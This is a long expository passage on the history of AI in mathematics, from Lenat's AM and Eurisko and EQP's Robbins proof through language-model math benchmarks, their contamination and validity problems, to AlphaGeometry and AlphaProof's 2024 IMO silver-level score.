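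*Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat's own assessment, describes two ideas that were new to him. One was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which begins 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24. The number 12 belongs because it has six divisors and no smaller number has more than four. Srinivasa Ramanujan had already published a long study of these numbers in 1915.

AM impressed people, and Lenat won a major AI prize for it in 1977. Haase recalls in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that it seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep" with surprisingly simple methods. But no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

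Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as an example of AI research that produces large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. Lenat had described a simple loop and a list of rules, but some of the published rules depended on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". Another rule raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, so Lenat could have steered AM towards ideas he recognised. Readers could not tell how much of the discovery came from the method in Lenat's thesis. McCarthy had made much the same complaint about AI papers ten years earlier.

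Lenat defended himself on many details but strongly agreed with the critics' general point. He said that a fundamental source of AM's power was writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) developed this explanation. Lisp is built from mathematical ideas such as lists, functions and recursion, so a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another program with a mathematical meaning. Lenat and Brown conceded that any system generating enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as concepts as sophisticated as AM's.

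This explains both why AM succeeded and why its success was hard to repeat in other fields. A small change to a short program about lists may yield the concept of length, but there was no reason to expect similar changes to yield useful concepts in law or medicine unless somebody first designed a language that suited the subject as well as Lisp suits elementary mathematics. Lenat and Brown thought looking for such languages was promising.

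AM also stopped producing good concepts within mathematics. Lenat and Brown thought this was because its rules of thumb suited the concepts it started with, and it could not find powerful new rules for the fields it reached later. Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to fix this by treating rules of thumb as concepts that it could change too. Adding them as another subject was harder than expected because they were long pieces of Lisp, and a small change to one usually produced nonsense. Lenat had to redesign the language so that each rule consisted of many short parts.

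Lenat's *EURISKO* reports results in several fields besides mathematics. The best known came from Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight with them. The journalist George Johnson reports that Eurisko easily won the 1981 tournament with a fleet based on principles the program had discovered, "with some help from its inventor". Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent.

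Eurisko is the best evidence in this period that a method from mathematics could work elsewhere. Still, Lenat had to prepare each subject for it, and Traveller has exact rules, so the program could compare fleets by simulating battles. The evidence is also hard to interpret because, as the computer scientist Tom Dietterich found, nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain AM's successes and failures. He called AM a success in its behaviour but "a methodological failure of AI".

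### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

EQP's result was much easier to judge, because it was a proof. The theorem is about Boolean algebra, which describes how words like "or" and "not" behave in logic. Below, *x* + *y* means "*x* or *y*" and *n*(*x*) means "not *x*". In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to produce all of Boolean algebra:

- *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*
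- (*x* + *y*) + *z* = *x* + (*y* + *z*)
- *n*(*n*(*x*) + *y*) + *n*(*n*(*x*) + *n*(*y*)) = *x*

Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third:

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*.

It is easy to show that this equation holds in every Boolean algebra, but it was hard to show that any system obeying it and the first two equations must be a Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington failed to prove this, as did the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

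In the early 1980s, Steve Winker, who worked with the automated reasoning group at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, used ideas from computer searches to prove by hand that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains two elements *C* and *D* with *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*). McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, explains how his program EQP completed the proof. It assumed that no such pair exists, added Robbins's equation, and searched for a contradiction.

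EQP searched by substituting equals for equals. Suppose it has the equations *n*(*n*(*y*)) = *y* and *n*(*x* + *n*(*x*)) = 0. Putting *n*(*y*) for *x* in the second gives *n*(*n*(*y*) + *n*(*n*(*y*))) = 0, and using the first to replace *n*(*n*(*y*)) with *y* gives *n*(*n*(*y*) + *y*) = 0. Each new equation can combine with all the others, so the number of equations grows extremely fast. William McCune limited it by discarding equations above a certain length. EQP also treated sums as the same if they differed only in the order or bracketing of their terms, which saved much work because a sum of four different terms can be written in 120 ways.

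EQP found the proof on October 10, 1996, after about eight days on one IBM RS/6000 processor, using about 30 megabytes of memory. To verify the result, McCune used it to guide an older program, Otter, to a more detailed proof, which a very simple third program then checked.

The New York Times reported the story that December. According to a slide from Arizona State University, the newspaper wrote that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Larry Wos, McCune's colleague at Argonne, told the newspaper, "It's a sign of power, of reasoning power" (Obermiller, 1997).

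McCune claimed only that EQP had proved the theorem automatically. His group's reply to the newspaper, Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, added that the theorem had no known practical uses. It also rejected the newspaper's statement that computers had previously proved only easy conjectures, which gave earlier programs more credit and made EQP look less like a sudden leap. On the day of the story, Burkhead (1996) pointed out in *breakthrough in AI* that people had supplied the conjecture, and that proving a theorem about Boolean algebra is very different from proving one about complex analysis.

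Even Wos did not expect machines like HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*. According to Obermiller, he said that recognising speech and expressing emotion had little to do with his field. He did expect automated reasoning to spread far beyond mathematics, and he had some evidence, because researchers were already using it to design circuits and check computer programs. AM was never used so widely. But circuits and programs also have exact rules, and a person had to write the problem in logic first. By "reasoning power" Wos meant the ability to draw conclusions from given statements, which is much narrower than general reasoning.

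### Moravec's paradox

Moravec offered an explanation of why machines could surpass people at mathematics and still be so limited. By 1976 he had contrasted MIT's algebra system with the disappointing results in seeing, hearing and common sense. His best-known account of this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, is in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

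Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it, and it feels harder than it is. In his early essay, he estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was at least 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) rated ordinary computers a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

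If he was right, it was a mistake to treat mathematics as one of the last steps towards human intelligence, because machines might master it early. Macsyma fits this view well. AM does not, because a program that could keep inventing concepts proved very difficult to build, although inventing concepts is as recent a skill as integration. EQP fits only partly. It solved a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, but people still proved almost all new theorems in 1996. The age of a skill cannot explain why a machine could prove this theorem and not the others.

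Whether a reliable check exists explains more. A program can check an integral by differentiating it, and a simple checker can verify EQP's proof line by line. In *Evaluating AM*, Lenat admits that AM's performance is very hard to judge because the program has no goal. AM had no certain test of whether a concept was worth pursuing, and Wang's 1958 program for finding interesting theorems had the same problem.

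The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticises the paradox more broadly in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He says that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both. Researchers find these tasks less interesting and tend to leave them out, and the remaining tasks make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. The paradox has also been a poor predictor of progress in AI. People cited computer vision as a typical hard problem until neural networks made rapid progress on it around 2012.

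Narayanan thinks it is more useful to distinguish closed domains, which have fully specified rules, from open ones, where reasoning needs common sense and often lacks quick, accurate feedback. This distinction fits the record of the symbolic programs better than the age of human skills does. Macsyma and EQP worked in closed domains, and Eurisko won its tournament in one. The distinction also accounts for Moravec's inclusion of common sense among the hard problems, which popular versions of the paradox leave out. He gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

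Lenat spent most of his later career on this problem. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could reason with. According to Moravec, the project's staff estimated they would need more than 100 million sentences.

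## What did rising scores on mathematics benchmarks show about language models?

Unlike Cyc, whose everyday knowledge was typed in by people, language models acquired theirs by learning to predict text. By 2020 a single model could translate, summarise and answer questions on many subjects, so researchers could compare the same program's results on mathematics and common-sense tests. Mathematics was one of these models' weakest subjects. Macsyma and EQP had been excellent at some mathematics but could do nothing else, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, could write a passable essay but often failed at school arithmetic.

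### Two benchmarks that early models failed

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Beth, who bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Each problem takes two to eight steps like these.

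After supervised fine-tuning on 7,500 of the problems, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, solved only about a third of the rest. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that a model writes its solution one piece at a time and has no way to correct itself, so one mistake can make the rest of the solution wrong. They estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to reach 80 percent by the same method. As an alternative that needed less compute, they trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was right. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

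*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a much harder benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. In one of the easier problems, Tom has six marbles. Three are yellow and look exactly alike, and the others are red, green and blue. The question is how many different groups of two he can choose. He can choose two yellow marbles, which is one group, or two marbles of different colours, which gives six more, so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to notice that there are two cases.

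Language models scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when it was introduced in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to a few university students. A doctoral student in computer science who disliked mathematics got 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to match the 40 percent. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 5.4 percent with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9 percent with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 6.9 to 40 percent would take another 26 tenfold increases, which gives roughly 10^35 parameters. They noted that larger models were solving most other text benchmarks without special effort, and concluded that MATH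 would probably require new algorithms.

### How the scores rose

The first big gains came from changing the prompt, the text that a person gives the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each problem. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The usual kind of example would give only the answer, 11, but theirs also gave the steps: two cans of three make 6 balls, and 5 plus 6 is 11. The next problem was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after the usual kind of example, but after an example with steps it wrote out the subtraction and addition and got 9.

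This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest models. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached 56.5 percent without fine-tuning on the problems. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters did not benefit, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. That may be why Hendrycks and colleagues had found that writing out a solution before answering made models slightly worse at MATH.

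Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps help. The model seems to have used what the steps contained, rather than just benefiting from more computation before it answered. When it printed a row of dots in place of the steps, it scored about the same as when it answered directly. It did no better when it wrote the explanation after the answer.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, added majority voting. The model solves each problem 40 times, with some randomness, and the most common final answer is used. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40 percent of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 15 percent of the time. In 40 attempts, it will give the right answer about 16 times and each wrong one at most about 6 times, so the vote will usually be right. Voting raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5 to 74.4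 percent.

Voting works only if separate attempts can reach exactly the same answer. It would be useless for the sick-leave policy in Simon's 1957 speech, because 40 drafts would all be different.

Google next improved the training data. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues trained PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, keeping the formulas intact, and called the result Minerva. Its largest version scored 33.6 percent on MATH, compared with 8.8 for PaLM, and majority voting raised this to 50.3. It also scored 65 percent on Poland's national mathematics exam for school students. A smaller version scored 57 percent, equal to the national average in 2021.

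Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that a model would need 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent on MATH. Minerva passed that score 15 months later with fewer than 10^12. Forecasters had also expected much slower progress. The parameter estimate assumed that only size would change, but the prompts, the voting and the training text changed too. Hendrycks and colleagues were partly right that size would not be enough, but the new methods were simple, and the underlying model was still an ordinary large language model.

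### Gains outside mathematics

Wang and colleagues tested the same models on common sense and school science. CommonsenseQA has questions such as where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, with five places to choose from. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions. The scores below, in percent, are for chain-of-thought prompting without voting:

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
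|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 51.4 | 42.9 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters) | 17.1 | 57.9 | 55.1 |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 56.5 | 79.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 79.0 | 83.6 |

The two models that were best at mathematics were also best at the other tests, which fits the ranking claim. But UL2 beat the earlier version of GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA despite doing much worse on GSM8K. The gain in mathematics also looks larger than it should, because guessing scores about 20 percent on CommonsenseQA and almost nothing on GSM8K. Larger size and better training probably improved all three scores, so the table does not show that improvement in mathematics raised the other two.

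Minerva is more informative because its developers changed mainly one thing, the amount of mathematical and scientific text. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and Lewkowycz and colleagues used its science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions, known as MMLU-STEM:

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 4.4 | 33.0 | 39.1 |
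| Minerva, 62 billion | 27.6 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 8.8 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
| Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6 | 58.8 | 63.9 |

The extra training improved every score, but by very different amounts. The larger model's MATH score almost quadrupled, while its GSM8K score rose by only 2.3 points and its MMLU-STEM score by 5.2. The smaller Minerva scored three times as high on MATH as the larger PaLM but did worse on both of the other tests, so choosing between them by MATH score would have meant picking the weaker model for science questions. MMLU-STEM is also an imperfect test of whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects, because some of its questions are mathematical and Minerva's training text included scientific papers.

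By 2025 the best models scored close to the maximum on MATH, and developers were reporting scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) instead. AIME is a contest for strong high school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Two versions with 15 problems each are set every year, so each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points in the AIME column below. The scores come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tested many models on the same benchmarks. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 MATH problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

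| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 52.6 | 6.7 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67.0 | 20.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 20.0 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.8 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.6 | 86.7 | 83.6 |

The smallest of these models scored slightly higher on its sample of MATH than Minerva had on the whole test with majority voting, although Minerva was more than 60 times larger. The last two rows show V3 and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built on the same base. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1 reason at length before answering. R1 solved 26 of the 30 AIME problems and V3 solved 16, but their MMLU-Pro scores were nearly identical.

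R1 also improved on V3 outside mathematics. On GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI assistants, such as finding and combining information, R1 scored 50.3 percent and V3 scored 20.0 percent. R1 gained almost nothing on MMLU-Pro. That test depends heavily on knowledge, which longer reasoning cannot supply. A forecaster who saw only the large gain on AIME could not have told whether to expect a large gain or almost none on either of these broader tests.

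### Contamination and practice

GSM8K and MATH have been on the public internet since 2021, so their problems may be in models' training data. One way to check for this contamination is to write new problems of equal difficulty and see whether models score lower on them.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The writers matched the number of steps in GSM8K's solutions and the size of its answers. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, so he must sell them at $44 each.

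Lower scores on the new problems would mean little if those problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues tested both sets on people. They showed participants four GSM8K problems and one new one, and offered a reward for identifying the new one. Participants succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. The new set was therefore about as hard as the old one, and perhaps slightly easier.

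Some models did up to 8 percent worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drops were most consistent among Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral. Scores also tended to drop further for models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), which suggests these models had partly memorised the problems. But the scores of the leading models of 2024 hardly dropped, and even Phi-2, which did 6 percent worse, solved more than half of the new problems.

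Zhang and colleagues think that a strong enough model learns to solve school arithmetic problems whether or not it has seen the test. They doubt that the leading developers were just more careful to remove test problems from their data, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of memorisation, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone. On this evidence, contamination inflated models' scores on school arithmetic, but most of the ability was real.

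A developer can also raise a score without a leak, by giving the model extensive practice on similar problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in Python code. Training on these raised the GSM8K score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6 to 68.2 percent. PaLM, which is about 400 times larger, had scored 56.5 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. The small model could really solve the problems, but nobody would expect it to match PaLM at much else. This is what Chollet means by buying skill, and a test of new problems in the same style would not detect it.

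Contamination can also mislead researchers about their training methods. In 2025 several teams reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, even when the rewards were random or given for wrong answers. This was strange, since a model should learn nothing useful from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the gains appeared mostly on MATH-500, AIME and AMC, another American contest, and that other models, such as Meta's Llama, seldom showed them. Qwen2.5's training text probably contained many of those problems. The researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length, which could not have been online beforehand. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these new problems.

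### Changing the wording

Someone who understands the problem about Beth's cookies can also solve it with a different name and different numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

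One of these says that Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table gives the scores, in percent, for some of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
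|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. Their paper became one of the best-known arguments against treating mathematics scores as evidence of reasoning. Critics soon challenged its results from changing the names and numbers in problems.

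Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected to Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original problems as exact, although it depends on luck as much as the score on any other set of 100. Phi-3-mini scored 85.0 on the originals and averaged 80.7 on the 50 rewritten sets, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points across those sets. Its original score was only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is not unusual. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, which they reject. They also note that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because all 25 answered the same 100 problems and so their results are not independent.

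Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. They also found that the rewritten problems contain larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought was not a serious issue. Allowing for the larger numbers made the change insignificant in 4 of the 8. For Phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculations, so its difficulty seems to have been with arithmetic. Only two models, one of them Gemma 2, seemed to be just repeating learned patterns.

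A statistically insignificant result does not prove that a model is unaffected, and 100 problems are too few to detect small effects. Still, the two critiques leave little support for a general claim about language models based on changing the names and numbers in problems.

They do not explain the results on problems with irrelevant details, which Długosz and colleagues left out of their study. GPT-4o fell from 95 to 63 percent, a drop too large to be chance. Some of the problems are confusing. In one, a person buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, plans to give some of each away, and asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but a human reader might also wonder why the donation is mentioned. School problems rarely include irrelevant details, so treating every number as relevant usually works. But a system that does this with the size of a kiwi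 cannot reliably tell which facts matter, which is the hard part of many everyday problems.

Stronger models did better. In the table, o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's models trained to reason at length, solved problems with two added conditions almost as well as the originals, and irrelevant details reduced its accuracy much less than that of the other models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post about models from 2026 on the forum LessWrong, notes that people still often cite the 2024 paper. All the models tested in that paper are now obsolete, so it is poor evidence about current ones.

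Models newer than those in the table still had this weakness. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a set of famous puzzles that researchers had changed to make them trivial. An example would be the missionaries and cannibals puzzle with a boat big enough for everyone. Leading models did very well on the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, often because they repeated parts of the original solution. They failed even when they could solve a problem with the same logic and a different story. A person who had worked out the original would be unlikely to make this mistake.

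### Right answers and full proofs

GSM8K, MATH and AIME grade only the final answer. On easy problems, models seldom reached a right answer by bad reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found that only two were correct by coincidence. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked Minerva's correct answers on MATH and estimated that 8 percent came from faulty or incomplete reasoning, but 30 percent did at the hardest of the five levels. A correct answer was therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems.

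Proof problems remove this shortcut, because there is no final answer to guess. In early 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* tested 11 of the best reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the next stage after AIME for the strongest American students. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised them, and people marked the full solutions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5 percent. Models of the same generation were already scoring very well on AIME.

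A human student with a high AIME score can usually write at least a partial proof, so people who interpreted a model's score as they would a student's overestimated how well the models could write proofs. The models had become very good at finding answers but were still bad at justifying them, probably in part because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers and not for sound arguments. By that summer, however, general-purpose models were writing proofs at the level of an olympiad gold medal.

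Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 and designed it to limit contamination and guessing. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, many at research level, and Epoch AI kept most of them private. The answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, which are hard to guess. At first, the leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, so Epoch AI held some back to check whether this gave the company an advantage. A high FrontierMath score is better evidence that a model can find difficult results than that it can prove them.

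### Construct validity

All these disputes involve what psychologists call construct validity. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical reasoning, and a test has construct validity if its scores accurately reflect the construct it is meant to measure. Kearns argues that AI researchers have mostly reported benchmark scores as if they were abilities, without checking the benchmarks' validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that only about half of the papers introducing them discussed validity, and nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

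The argument about GSM-Symbolic is partly about what the test measures. If mathematical reasoning includes accurate arithmetic, Phi-2's trouble with large numbers is a failure of reasoning. Długosz and colleagues think it isn't, because the model correctly worked out what to calculate. A valid test of mathematical reasoning can still be a poor test of general reasoning, and they leave open whether solving school problems is a good measure of the latter.

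Combining many benchmarks, as Kearns suggests, reduces the effect of random errors such as wrongly marked answers, because they tend to cancel out, but it cannot remove a fault that the benchmarks share. GSM8K, MATH and AIME all publish their problems and grade only final answers, so a model that has seen the problems, or that finds answers without being able to justify them, will score too high on all three. Averaging these scores would make a forecaster more confident in the wrong conclusion.

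Adding tests with different weaknesses is more useful, and past results suggest which ones. New problems in a familiar style lowered scores by a few points at most, and hardly affected the best models. Adding irrelevant details to problems lowered GPT-4o's score by a third, and models with high AIME scores scored close to zero when their full proofs were marked. In early 2025, a forecaster who wanted to know how well a model could reason about mathematics would therefore have learned most from its proofs for unpublished problems, and next most from whether its answers stayed correct when the questions were reworded.

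## What did the mathematical olympiad results show?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires full proofs, which the leading language models could rarely write in early 2025. Each country sends up to six school students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, drawn from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement). Markers give each proof up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. A right answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. Roughly the top 8 percent of contestants win gold and the next 16 percent win silver.

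AI systems reached a silver-medal score in 2024 and a gold-medal score in 2025. The 2024 systems could only prove theorems, while the 2025 systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Comparing them is a good way to see how much winning a medal depends on the kind of system.

### AlphaGeometry

In January 2024, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, described AlphaGeometry, a specialised system for plane geometry from Google DeepMind. It combines a small language model with a symbolic deduction engine, which is a program that applies fixed rules to a list of known facts. Suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too:

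1. The engine derives every fact it can from the given ones, but does not reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests an extra point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine tries again. BD now equals DC, so the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides. They are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

If the engine still fails, the model adds another point. One problem from the 2015 olympiad required three added points. The engine makes all the deductions, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a proof invalid.

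Choosing the extra points is hard because there are infinitely many possibilities, and few human geometry proofs exist in a form a program can learn from. Trinh and colleagues therefore generated their own examples. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, used the engine to derive facts from them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof used. Some of those points were not needed to state the fact, so they served as examples of useful additions. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used extra points.

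The language model trained on nothing else. It had 151 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and a vocabulary of 757 symbols for describing figures and proofs, so it could not read an ordinary sentence. The researchers compared several methods on 30 geometry problems from past olympiads:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing full proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, which turns geometry into algebra | 10 |
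| The engine alone | 14 |
| The engine, with extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| The engine, with extra points from human rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry came close to the average gold medallist on these 25 problems, but its symbolic engine solved more than half of them without any language model. GPT-4, by far the most general system in the table, solved none and so ranked last.

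A later program further weakens the inference from geometry to general reasoning. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a similar engine that chooses its extra points by rules of thumb and also reaches gold-medal level in geometry. Similarly, Hao Wang proved the Logic Theorist's theorems with a simpler procedure in 1958.

Even within geometry, AlphaGeometry's formal language could not express inequalities or problems that mix geometry with counting. When these are included in the total, it solved 54 percent of IMO geometry problems since 2000. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports 84 percent for its successor, which had a richer formal language and a stronger language model. According to *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026), the expanded formal language covers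 only about 88 percent of the problems from 2000 to 2024.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind built a second system, AlphaProof, for problems outside plane geometry. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it learned to write proofs in Lean. AlphaProof is based on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and it treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a short command that changes the list. For example, one tactic replaces the goal "*P* and *Q*" with the separate goals *P* and *Q*. The player wins when Lean accepts the whole proof.

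Training had four stages:

1. A neural network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict computer code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.
3. A version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove those statements. The network suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained, a search program explored the most promising sequences, and Lean checked them. The network then trained on the successful attempts, and the cycle began again.

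Each tactic had a reward of −1, which encouraged short proofs. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving a mistranslated statement. The fourth stage alone took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

Before answering the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further on variants of each one, such as simpler cases and generalisations. Gemini and other programs wrote hundreds of thousands of these variants per problem. On 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33 percent when given two minutes per problem on one chip. It solved 58 percent with the extra training, which used an average of 500 chip-days per problem. With the extra training, it solved 76 percent of the number theory problems and 73 percent of the algebra problems, but only 20 percent of the combinatorics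 problems.

### The silver-medal score of 2024

At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. AlphaProof disproved 99 percent of the candidates for problem 1 but only 7 percent for problem 6. It then spent two to three days on each proof.

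AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave full marks to AlphaProof's three proofs. Together, the two systems scored 28 points, one point below the threshold for a gold medal.

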